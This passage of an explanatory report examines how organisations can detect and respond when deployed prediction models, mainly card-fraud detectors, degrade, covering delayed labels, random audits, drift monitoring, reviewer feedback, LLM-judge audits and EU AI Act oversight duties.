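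If the same relationship held when one clinician's reminders rose from three to six per visit, the acceptance rate would fall by about two thirds (0.7³ is 0.34). The clinician would accept about 30% fewer reminders despite receiving twice as many. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, who may have had different patients, so this is only a rough illustration. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

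A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a sound response to a duplicate or irrelevant alert. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* provides stronger evidence of harm. In that review, 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms, including ones that could have indicated a patient was deteriorating, and some hospitals turned alarms off.

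A few faulty alerts can cause much of the overload. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an audit of 3.7 million interruptive alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023. Eleven of the 1,500 alert types accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of those eleven had increased sharply over those months. Correcting or removing such alerts can free more of clinicians' attention than raising all thresholds, which would also hide useful alerts.

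The sepsis alerts of spring 2020 are a rare case in which researchers measured the workload during a known change in patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts because of the increase, but the increase continued elsewhere. Wong and colleagues counted 1,504 alerts a day across the four health systems five weeks after their first COVID-19 cases, up from 1,363 two weeks earlier. By then, 23% of patients had an alert. Pausing the alerts immediately removed the extra work, along with any correct warnings.

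## Can an organisation tell that its model has stopped working?

An organisation can usually find out that its model has got worse, but often late, and seldom from the cases its reviewers see. A fraud model can miss far more frauds while the alerts sent to reviewers look as good as before. To find the missed frauds, someone has to check cases that the model passed, or wait for the people affected to complain. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians in hospitals often check deployed models by hand and only sporadically, and patients may already have been seriously harmed by the time anyone notices a decline.

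### Outcomes that are missing or late

*Selective labels* are true outcomes that an organisation learns only for cases it treated in a certain way. In bail, the standard example, the court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those who were detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the problem is common wherever a decision screens people in or out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

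How a bank handles a card payment also affects what it learns about the payment. An investigator's call settles an alert within minutes, and a dispute may later expose a fraudulent payment that the bank approved. But if the bank blocked a payment automatically, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate.

*Label delay* is the time between a decision and the discovery of the true outcome. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured it using chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) on payments that Ant International, a payments company, handled in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had reached the company by late October, 64% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99.4% within 120. The true delays are slightly longer, because these figures leave out any chargebacks still to come.

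Delays in reporting fraud can hide a moderate decline in a model's performance. Suppose a bank's missed frauds rise from 40 a day to 60, and cardholders eventually dispute all of them at the pace that Han and colleagues measured. Thirty days after a day with 60 missed frauds, the bank has received about 38 disputes about that day. That looks normal next to the final total of 40 for a day before the rise. The bank would notice the problem only if it compared the 38 with the 26 disputes it had received about the earlier day after 30 days. Even that comparison fails if cardholders start reporting faster or slower than before.

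Late outcomes can also make a good model look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 385 users who were not on the platform's list of known fraudsters. Anyone who relied on the list would have counted them all as false alarms. The researchers checked a random 20 of the 385 about 15 months later and found that the platform had deactivated all 20 accounts. Because the sample was small, the share of real fraudsters among the 385 could still be as low as about 86%, but the detector was clearly more precise than it appeared from the list.

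### The card example after a new kind of fraud

Suppose the bank in the earlier example still handles 100,000 payments a day and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. There are still 200 frauds a day of the familiar kind, and the model flags 160 of them, as before. Thieves have also started testing stolen cards with small subscription payments, which adds 100 frauds a day. The model flags only 5 of these.

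| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 300 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 165 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 840 | 835 |
| Precision | 16% | 16.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 55% |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 135 |

The bank now misses more than three times as many frauds, but its investigators have almost no way to notice. Each of the ten investigators checks 100 alerts a day and finds 16.5 frauds on average instead of 16. Chance moves that number up or down by about 4 from day to day. The small increase also looks reassuring, because it means precision has gone up.

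Five of the new frauds reach the team each day, so an observant investigator may spot the pattern, and a bank should make it easy to report. But investigators can't tell from these five how many others got through, because they would see the same five whether the model had missed none or 950.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they check an AI's labels. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model marked job postings as remote or not. Someone who read only a sample of the postings marked remote would have found the label almost always right, but would not have learned how many remote jobs the model had missed.

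*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the flagged cases can solve this problem. Two banks could have identical flagged payments and investigation results even if none of the approved payments at the first bank were fraudulent and all of those at the second were. A method that uses only the results for flagged payments would get the same information from both banks, so it would have to give both the same upper limit on missed fraud. To be right about the second bank, that limit would have to be the entire pool of approved payments, which would make it useless to the first. Real banks know from complaints that most approved payments are honest, but the proof shows that they cannot learn this from their investigators' results.

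### Random audits of approved payments

In a *random audit*, the bank picks approved payments at random, whatever their scores, and checks them. The table shows how many frauds the bank could expect to find and how much work this would involve if checking a payment takes as long as reviewing an alert.

| Approved payments audited | Expected frauds before | Expected frauds after | Working days for one investigator |
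|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 14 | 100 |

An audit of 1,000 payments is too small to be much use, because it would find at least one fraud a third of the time before the change and none a quarter of the time after it. An audit of 10,000 is far better. If the bank raised the alarm whenever it found nine or more frauds, it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of audits before the change and detect the change in about 93% of audits after it.

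The difficulty is the time the audits take. All ten investigators would need ten working days to do 10,000 audits, with no time left for alerts. One investigator doing only audits would need 100 days, during which the model would miss about 9,500 more frauds than it used to.

Finding no frauds is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an audit of n payments finds none, the bank can be 95% confident that the fraud rate among approved payments is below

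1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 audits the limit is 0.30%, which still allows for about 296 missed frauds a day. To rule out 100 or more missed frauds a day, the bank would need about 3,000 audits without a single fraud. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can do much better. Showing that fewer than m frauds are hidden among N approved payments requires a number of checks proportional to N/m, even if the bank uses earlier results to choose each payment to check and knows the outcome of every flagged case.

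A bank that suspects a particular type of payment can find missed fraud with far fewer audits. If the 95 new frauds that the model misses each day are all among 5,000 small subscription payments, 1,000 audits of those payments would find about 19. But the bank has to suspect subscriptions first, and it would learn nothing about other payments. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, therefore recommend analysing targeted samples separately from random ones. Their article is about AI systems that grade medical notes written by other AI systems, which poses the same problem of finding errors that the first check missed.

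They also advise hiding the AI's verdict from the auditors, who might otherwise follow it. If disagreements between the AI and a person trigger a further check, they advise checking a random sample of agreements too, because the AI and the person may have made the same mistake. In card fraud, an auditor who sees only the record of a small subscription payment may miss the fraud, as the model did, so the audit needs a call to the cardholder. If auditors recognised only half the frauds they checked, 10,000 audits would find 2 before the change and 7 after it.

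### Monitoring the inputs instead

Because outcomes are slow and audits expensive, many organisations monitor what they can measure at once: the model's inputs and its scores. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides the values of a feature into ranges and compares each range's share of cases with its share in an earlier period. The index is the sum, over all ranges, of

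(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

It equals 0 if nothing has changed, and financial firms often treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this kind of monitoring on 590,540 online purchases made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then tracked its scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features over five later 30-day periods. He combined these signals with the age and completeness of the known outcomes into a single health score. He then altered the data in three ways and counted a change as detected if the health score fell clearly below its value for the unaltered data.

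| What changed | Periods in which the monitoring detected it |
|---|---|
| Inputs only (random noise added to three features) | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes only (a growing share of frauds relabelled as genuine) | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2% by the final period, but the monitoring results were identical to those for the unaltered data. They could not have differed, because Solozobov computed these signals from inputs and scores that he had not changed. The signals would also stay the same under pure concept drift in any other dataset.

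The perfect result for altered inputs is less general, because the artificial noise was strong and Solozobov could compare each altered period with an unaltered copy of itself, which no real organisation has. The new fraud in the card example alters the inputs only slightly. If small subscription payments normally make up 5% of the total, 100 more raise their share to 5.1%. The index for that feature would be about 0.00002, one ten-thousandth of the usual alarm level.

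Lowering the alarm level would catch smaller changes but would also set off many more alarms over harmless ones. Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) suggests how often this can happen. It applied similar monitoring to 1.37 million loans from the US lender Lending Club, using a model trained on loans from 2008 and never updated. Lenders wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether borrowers repay, so an early warning would be valuable. Changing only the recorded defaults again moved none of the signals. But even without any artificial change, the alert level was "critical" every year from 2011 to 2018, because borrowers and lending standards kept changing. From 2012 all the monitors were already above their limits, so artificial changes to the inputs moved the underlying measurements but could not raise the alert level. Solozobov calls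 the design a stress test, and few lenders would keep a model unchanged for that long.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. The shop can wait if a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of customers. It needs to retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave. If someone has changed the format of the data, an engineer needs to repair it. Staff have to check other records, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to find out which of these happened.

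### Old audits and current risk

Random audits cover cases that reviewers don't see, but their results describe the past. Deng proves that past results can't by themselves guarantee anything about the payments a bank is approving now. The bank knows all its payments and scores so far, and every audit result that has arrived. This information is equally consistent with none of today's automatically approved payments being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent. The bank would make the same decision in both cases, so no rule based on this information can guarantee that today's fraud rate is below any limit short of 100%.

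The second situation is extremely unlikely, but that judgement depends on a belief about how fast fraud can change. Deng concludes that an organisation has to state that belief as a number. It can use past experience to choose the number, but it can't confirm from the scores and inputs that the number still holds.

Deng builds an audit method on this idea. The organisation first sets a limit on each kind of error, for example that at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent and at most 5% of automatically blocked ones may be honest. It also states the fastest rise in each error rate that it is prepared to assume. The length of a period depends on the data: Deng used days for one dataset and hours for another. In each period, the method works as follows:

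1. Choose payments for audit at random, giving each the same known chance, including payments that the system would otherwise decide automatically.
2. Use only the audit results that have arrived by now.
3. For each possible threshold, take the audits from a time window fixed in advance, and count the audits, the errors and the average age of the results.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate, add an allowance for the age of the results, and accept the threshold only if the total is within the organisation's limit.
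5. Approve automatically up to the highest accepted threshold, and block automatically from the lowest accepted one. If no threshold passes for one of these actions, stop automating it.
6. If the two automatic ranges overlap, keep the automatic approvals and stop the automatic blocks.
7. Send all other payments to reviewers, and count the audits as part of the reviewers' workload.

The test in step 4 is

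U + L × A ≤ α

where U is the upper confidence limit, L the assumed fastest rise in the error rate per period, A the average age of the audits and α the limit. A longer window contains more audits, which lowers U, but they are older, which raises A.

Deng describes one day of online purchases. The bank had 6,643 audit results with an average age of about 15 days, and 85 of the audited payments were fraudulent. This gave an upper limit of 1.906% on the fraud rate among approved payments, just within the allowed 2%, so the system could approve payments scored up to 0.0373. Of the day's 3,267 payments, it approved 2,777 automatically and sent 490 to reviewers, who also had 308 audits to do. The true fraud rate among the approved payments was later found to be 1.48%.

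That decision assumed that the fraud rate was not rising. Over 15 days, the margin of 0.094 percentage points would cover a rise of only about 0.006 points a day. If the organisation had allowed for a faster rise, this threshold would have failed.

### How much automation the audits allowed

Deng tried the method on three public datasets: online purchases, two days of European card payments, and Bitcoin transactions. The table gives averages for an organisation that assumes no rise in risk. The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated payments.

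| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approved payments | Share audited | Automated | Reviewed, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases (IEEE-CIS) | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

On average, fraud among the approved payments stayed below the limit in all three. The average for the Bitcoin transactions was close to the limit, at 1.93%, and errors exceeded the limit in about a fifth of the individual periods.

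More auditing sometimes reduced the amount of human review. With online purchases and a three-day delay, people reviewed 27.0% of payments at a 5% audit rate but 23.2% at a 10% rate, because the evidence at the lower rate supported less automation. At a 30% rate, the share rose to 37.6% because the audits themselves took so much time.

The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of change. When the organisation assumed that the risk could rise each day by 1% of its limit, the automated share of online purchases fell from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% a day the share was 5.4%, and at 5% it was zero. A bank therefore has an incentive to assume slow change, which is dangerous if the true rate is higher. Deng simulated cases in which the true risk was slightly above the limit. The method wrongly allowed automation in at most 4% of trials when the assumed rate was correct, but in up to 61% when it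 was half the true rate.

No bank has yet shown that it can run the method. The datasets contained no real audits and no decisions by analysts, so Deng simulated the audits by hiding the known outcomes and revealing a random selection of them after a delay. The simulation assumes that every audit identifies the outcome correctly. The main delay was three periods (three days for online purchases and three hours for card payments), far shorter than the chargeback delays that Han and colleagues measured. A telephone audit could be that quick if cardholders answer.

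Staffing would be a bigger obstacle for the bank in the example. Auditing 10% of its 99,000 approved payments would take 99 investigators, and it has ten. The bank would also need a limit much lower than 2%, because the new kind of fraud raises the fraud rate among approved payments only from 0.04% to 0.14%. A limit of 0.1% would be about right, but an allowance large enough to cover such a sudden jump would use up 96% of that limit before the bank counted any fraud.

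### Complaints and appeals

Complaints are the easiest information to get about approved payments. In the card example, they would eventually reveal the problem, because missed frauds more than triple and each victim can spot the fraud on a bank statement. But people overlook small payments. If cardholders reported all of the 40 familiar frauds that the model misses but only a third of the 95 new ones, the bank would receive about 72 reports for each day's payments instead of 135.

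Many complaints are also rejected. In the figures for Brazil's instant payments that Zeimarani and colleagues used, customers contested 0.030% of payments, but the process accepted complaints about only 0.0056% of payments, fewer than one in five of those contested. A rise in complaints can therefore mean more fraud or just more people who know how to complain. Counting only accepted complaints would still miss fraud that nobody reports.

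Card fraud is also a favourable case for noticing errors, because the victim usually finds out. A child whose case the hotline dropped is unlikely to complain about a risk score, and a patient with a missed tumour may not learn of it for years.

Appeals mostly reveal cases that were wrongly flagged, rather than cases the model missed. Customers appeal when a bank blocks an honest payment, and users of an online platform appeal when it removes a harmless post. Fraudsters whose payments went through have no reason to appeal. In the card example, the number of genuine payments flagged only falls from 840 to 835, so the number of appeals would hardly change. Appeals would be more informative if the model started to flag many more honest customers.

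### Override rates

A rising override rate can mean that reviewers are seeing more errors. In the earlier example, it rose from 8.5% to 15.5% when the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. But reviewers might also override more because of a new policy or new colleagues, so Solozobov warns that an organisation can't use such signals to tell a failing model from other changes in the workplace.

A steady override rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 80% and the new errors are harder to spot, so reviewers correct only 20% of all errors instead of 40%. If they still wrongly override 5% of correct answers, the override rate would fall slightly, from 8.5% to 8%, although the model makes twice as many errors. In Kopanitsa's study of hospital systems, staff responses to alerts likewise had no clear association with the model's calibration.

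In alert review, investigators can override only the alerts they receive. They would dismiss 84% of alerts before the new fraud appears and 83.5% afterwards. An organisation can learn from overrides only if it finds out whether they were correct and also checks a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted.

### Missing data

Kopanitsa's hospital data suggest that counts of missing and late inputs may give an early warning. Leest and colleagues distinguish these checks from the search for real changes in the world. The checks compare incoming data with rules about format, permitted values and completeness, and can often point an engineer to the fault.

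Data-quality checks do not reveal a fraudster whose payment has a complete and accurate record. They can also miss a fault that produces plausible values. In Allegheny County, faulty queries returned zeros instead of blanks, so a count of missing values would have missed the fault. Checking how often each input was zero, or comparing a few families' inputs with their files, might have found it.

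## Can reviewers' decisions keep the model up to date?

Reviewers' decisions can keep a model up to date on the kinds of case they see. In card fraud, a few thousand recent decisions have proved more useful than millions of outcomes that arrived late. But reviewers label few of the cases the model lets through, and if they see the model's answer before deciding, a new model trained on their labels can repeat its mistakes. Retraining is also slow, so a bank facing a new kind of fraud usually needs a quicker response as well.

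### From one phone call to the next model

At the company Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, if an investigator calls a cardholder about a flagged payment and the cardholder doesn't recognise it, the investigator records a fraud and blocks the card. Investigators typically check the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels (recorded outcomes). The company usually retrains the model once, at the end of the day, and the new version scores the next day's payments.

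The company also gets more labels, but later, from cardholders' disputes and from payments that nobody disputed in time. These delayed labels cover nearly every payment, but fraud may have changed by the time they arrive. Investigators' feedback is recent and includes a high proportion of fraud, but it covers only cards with a suspicious payment.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then average their scores:

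score(x) = 0.5 F(x) + 0.5 D(x)

F(x) is the feedback model's estimate that payment x is fraudulent, and D(x) is the delayed model's. When the two models' weights were changed daily, even the best weights chosen with hindsight barely improved on equal ones.

They tested the design on more than 75 million online payments, assuming that investigators check 100 cards a day. The table shows how many of those 100 cards were fraudulent on average when delayed labels took 15 days to arrive.

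| What the model learned from | 2013 data | 2014–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels, never updated | 20 | 23 |
| Delayed labels, updated daily | 24 | 24 |
| Feedback and delayed labels mixed in one model | 25 | 25 |
| Every payment from the last 15 days, with outcomes known at once | 27 | 31 |
| Feedback only | 35 | 36 |
| Separate feedback and delayed models, averaged | 38 | 38 |

With daily retraining on delayed labels, the model caught only one to four more fraudulent cards than with no retraining. Adding feedback through a separate model caught another 14. The use of more recent data explains only part of this gain, because a model trained on feedback alone also beat the hypothetical model that learned every recent outcome immediately. Feedback consists mostly of suspicious payments, so a model trained on it learns to tell frauds from honest payments that look like frauds, which is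 the skill needed to choose payments for investigators to check.

The feedback model was much worse at ranking payments overall. In a test on the 2014–2015 data with a seven-day delay, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for both the delayed model and the average of the two. A bank that used only feedback would therefore have a model that works well near the top of the list but poorly elsewhere.

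### Why mixing the labels did worse

The mixed model was trained on both kinds of label but found hardly more fraud than the model without feedback. In an earlier version of the work, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), the system had 700 recent verdicts from reviewers and about 2.6 million delayed labels (16 days at about 160,000 payments a day), so the verdicts had little influence when a single model learned from both.

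The difference can be largest just after a change. In one test, the researchers joined payments from October 2013 directly to payments from September 2014. Before the join, 76% of the mixed model's top 100 alerts were frauds, compared with 79% for the separate models. In the month after it, the shares fell to 39% for the mixed model and 59% for the separate models.

A standard statistical correction for unrepresentative samples also failed. It gives less weight to cases that were likely to enter the sample, but in fraud review those are the likely frauds. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the feedback model, the share of frauds among the top alerts dropped from 73% to 68% in the later data and from 73% to 59% in the earlier data. They used a different version of the learning method for this test, which may explain some of the drop.

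All these tests assume that investigators never make mistakes and that every fraud is known after 7 or 15 days. Real disputes take longer. In Ant International's data, more than a third of chargebacks arrived over 30 days after the payment, so a bank with a 15-day limit would already have recorded those frauds as genuine payments.

### Choosing which cases to label

When reviewers can label only a limited number of cases, an organisation can use *active learning* to choose some of them. This method selects the cases expected to improve the model most, such as those with the least certain predictions, rather than only the riskiest.

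Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared several ways to choose which 100 payments to check each day, using a stream of 12 million payments over 60 days. The baseline was to check the 100 riskiest. Replacing five of these with random payments made the model significantly less precise, and replacing five with payments the model was uncertain about brought no improvement.

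The rarity of fraud helps to explain this. Five random checks a day come to 300 over the whole test, and at a fraud rate of 0.2% they would find 0.6 frauds on average. Uncertain cases were hardly better. Among cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51, only 0.35% were fraudulent, compared with 62% of those above 0.99. (The researchers had trained the model on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, so its scores were far from calibrated.)

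The best method took no investigator time. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine. About two of these would have been frauds, but precision among the top 100 alerts still improved by 5.84%. The added payments gave the model examples of ordinary shopping, which investigators rarely see. Precision was highest with about 4,000 such payments a day and fell when the researchers added many more. A few thousand ordinary payments can therefore help, although millions of them outweigh the investigators' feedback.

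This is weak evidence against random checks as a safeguard. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work by Žliobaitė and others, who found that random checks work better when changes occur far from the cases a model is unsure about. Five checks a day were too few to find such a change, and the 60-day test left little time for the benefit to appear.

Active learning is easier to justify for malware, which is far more common among apps than fraud is among payments. An analyst can also examine an app without phoning anyone. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) proposes a monthly cycle, which *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) sets out step by step:

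1. The current detector classifies the month's new apps and gives each an uncertainty score.
2. Analysts label the most uncertain apps, up to a fixed budget.
3. The developers add these apps to the training data and retrain the detector, starting from its existing parameters.
4. The new detector classifies the next month's apps.

The uncertainty score depends on how similar a new app is to known ones. The developers train the detector to place malicious apps from the same family close together. Malicious apps from different families go somewhat further apart, but still closer to each other than to harmless apps. Malware from an unseen family should therefore be closer to known malware than to harmless apps.

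However, if the detector confidently classifies new malware as harmless, the malware gets a low uncertainty score and no analyst labels it. Even an analyst's label may be incomplete. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) notes that labels for what a malicious app does often come from technical reports or from running the app, and can be uncertain or missing.

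### Labels that repeat the model's errors

A fraud investigator can ask the cardholder whether a transaction was genuine, but content moderators and radiologists often have to rely on their own judgment. They sometimes see the model's suggestion while deciding, and their labels can then repeat its errors.

In the earlier example, the model is right on 70% of cases, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors and spoil 5% of its right answers. Out of 100 labels, 21.5 are wrong, and 18 of those repeat the model's mistake. A new model trained on these labels would learn the mistakes as correct answers. The old model would also appear to be 84.5% accurate instead of 70%, because it agrees with 84.5% of the labels.

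Delayed labels in card fraud have a similar flaw. If cardholders report only a third of the 95 subscription frauds that the bank misses each day, the bank eventually records the other 63 as genuine. The 5,000 small subscription payments a day include 100 frauds, or 2%, but the training data would show only about 37, or 0.7%. A new model that fitted these data perfectly would understate the risk by almost two thirds. Thieves can therefore distort the training data by keeping their payments small, because small frauds are rarely investigated and often go unreported.

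Systems that update themselves without reviewers are at even greater risk of learning the wrong behaviour. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies software that learns a computer's normal behaviour and raises an alert when something unusual happens. Regular updates stop the software from raising alerts about every newly installed program, but they can also lead it to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal.

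Updating can also make a model forget older patterns, and the usual remedy is to include some old examples each time it is retrained. Ying and colleagues describe a paradox in choosing those examples. A system that could already tell which ones were malicious wouldn't need further training to detect attacks, but a system that can't may learn to treat attacks as normal behaviour. Their system reuses only unusual activity that shows no suspicious signs. On simulated attacks, its precision was 29% to 54% higher than that of earlier systems, depending on whether they counted time windows, whole activity graphs or single processes. An attack with no suspicious signs could still enter the training data.

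Forgetting also matters in card fraud detection. A model trained on only the last 30 days of data starts each December holiday season with no examples from the previous one.

### When a better model makes a worse team

Even an update based on correct labels can do harm. Reviewers learn which cases a model tends to get wrong and check those. If a new version gets different cases wrong, they may accept its errors.

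Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 payments, 500 domestic and 500 foreign. They accept the model's answers on the domestic payments, where it has been reliable. They check its answers on the foreign ones and correct 60% of its errors there. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic payments the model gets right | 490 | 430 |
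| Foreign payments the model gets right | 350 | 460 |
| Total the model gets right alone | 840 | 890 |
| Errors reviewers correct (foreign only) | 90 | 24 |
| Total the team gets right | 930 | 914 |

The new model is five percentage points more accurate, but the team is 1.6 points less accurate. If the reviewers learned to check domestic payments equally well, the team would get 956 right, so the harm may be temporary. But it would return with every update that moved the errors, and daily retraining could move them often.

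Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update *compatible* if it fits users' earlier experience of the model. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose retraining with an added penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. A larger penalty keeps the model closer to what users expect but may reduce accuracy somewhat, and the developer chooses the balance.

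After concept drift, the penalty has to be computed from recent outcomes. An old model may have been right to pass small subscription payments last year but wrong to pass them now, and a penalty based on last year's outcomes would discourage the change the bank needs. Before a release, a bank can also run both versions of the model on the same recent cases and show reviewers where the new errors are.

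### Independent first labels for language-model judges

Companies increasingly use language models as "judges" to grade the output of other AI systems, and these judges also need human labels to stay accurate. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta collects these labels for judges that grade customer-service conversations.

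The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, that label is final. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a few experts can overrule them. Depending on the cause of a disagreement, the company retrains the human reviewer, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge. Labelling independently keeps the judge's errors from influencing the reviewer, and recording a judgement first has the same effect in other settings. But if the judge and the reviewer make the same mistake, it still becomes the final label.

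Luo and Gao score a judge by the share of true failures it flags minus the share of acceptable conversations it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0. One panel of judges had been in use for over a year, and tests of its individual parts had all looked acceptable. But when the company first checked the panel against independent audits, it scored −0.02 at detecting failures that were the AI agent's own fault. The human reviewers working alongside it had masked the problem. Over repeated audits and revisions, the score rose to 0.55.

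People and judges together also did better than either alone. When deciding whether one agent had completed its task, the combined process was right 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. For another agent, the figures were 82%, 75% and 75%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error. The company also changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training at the same time, so the gains can't be credited to independent labels alone.

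For one agent, both the human reviewers and the judge also stopped improving after four and a half months, then stayed level for ten weeks. After that, the human labels always matched the auditors' labels. Luo and Gao treat this agreement as a loss of measurement, not as proof that the reviewers were perfect.

Netflix uses a smaller weekly check for the LLM judges that screen short explanations of its recommendations. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, including some the judge rejected and extra ones for new titles. The check treats the majority verdict as correct and triggers an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

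This limit allows for weeks when the cases are hard, but it also falls when raters are careless. If three raters catch 88%, 90% and 92% of bad explanations, the judge must catch at least 86%. If they catch 70%, 90% and 95%, the judge needs to catch only about 59%.

After an alert, the company would rewrite the judge's instructions using the newly rated examples. A person must approve the new version, and the company keeps the old one in case it has to go back. No alert occurred during the five-week trial, so this process is untested in live use. The weekly reading was still useful because raters found explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing, and experts revised the guidelines.

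Reviewers' written reasons can improve an automated judge's instructions more than their verdicts alone. Kong and colleagues compared instructions revised from verdicts with instructions revised from both verdicts and reasons. For one of three criteria, verdicts alone produced no usable improvement, while adding reasons helped the judge reject more bad explanations and accept slightly more good ones. For another, the original instructions already worked so well that neither method made much difference.

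### Responses that are faster than retraining

Retraining on feedback would be slow in the card example, because only five of the new frauds reach investigators each day. After 15 days the bank would have 75 examples among thousands of other verdicts.

An analyst can write a rule on the first day of a new fraud. In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a rule sets the fraud score to 0.95 if the card's previous payment was on another continent less than an hour ago. The company's investigators add such rules when new frauds appear and remove those that cause too many false alarms, but they can't edit the model this way.

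A rule that flagged all 5,000 small subscription payments would need 50 more investigators, so the bank needs a narrower one. Suppose investigators notice that the thieves favour a few merchants, and that 300 payments a day to those merchants include 60 of the missed frauds. Then 20% of those payments would be fraudulent, compared with 16.5% of current alerts. The bank could review them in place of its 300 lowest-scoring alerts. It would also collect 60 new examples of fraud a day for retraining instead of relying on five.

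Rules have limits too. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, they catch only fraud methods that investigators have already discovered and that show up in a few features. Thieves can also move to other merchants, perhaps within days.

Withdrawing the model is the fastest response, but it is practical only if people can manage without it. When the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors were still seeing every patient. If the bank switched off its fraud model and had investigators check 1,000 random payments, they would find about 3 frauds a day instead of 165. Going back to an earlier version is safer if a recent update caused the problem. It would not help against the subscription fraud, because the earlier version was not trained on it either.

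## Do legal requirements for human review protect people when models degrade?

Legal requirements for human review mainly protect people whose cases a reviewer sees, so they do much less when a model stops flagging the right cases. Rules that make an organisation measure performance over time are the most likely to reveal that failure. In the European Union, the most important of these rules will have little practical effect before December 2027.

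### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or decide which emergency patients to treat first. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name is the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*.

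Article 14 is mostly about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
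- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the duty to make people aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard, since general reminders that AI makes mistakes barely helped participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

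Article 26 covers deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes these duties:

- Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Where the deployer controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and inform the provider where relevant.
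- Suspend the system and alert the authorities if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

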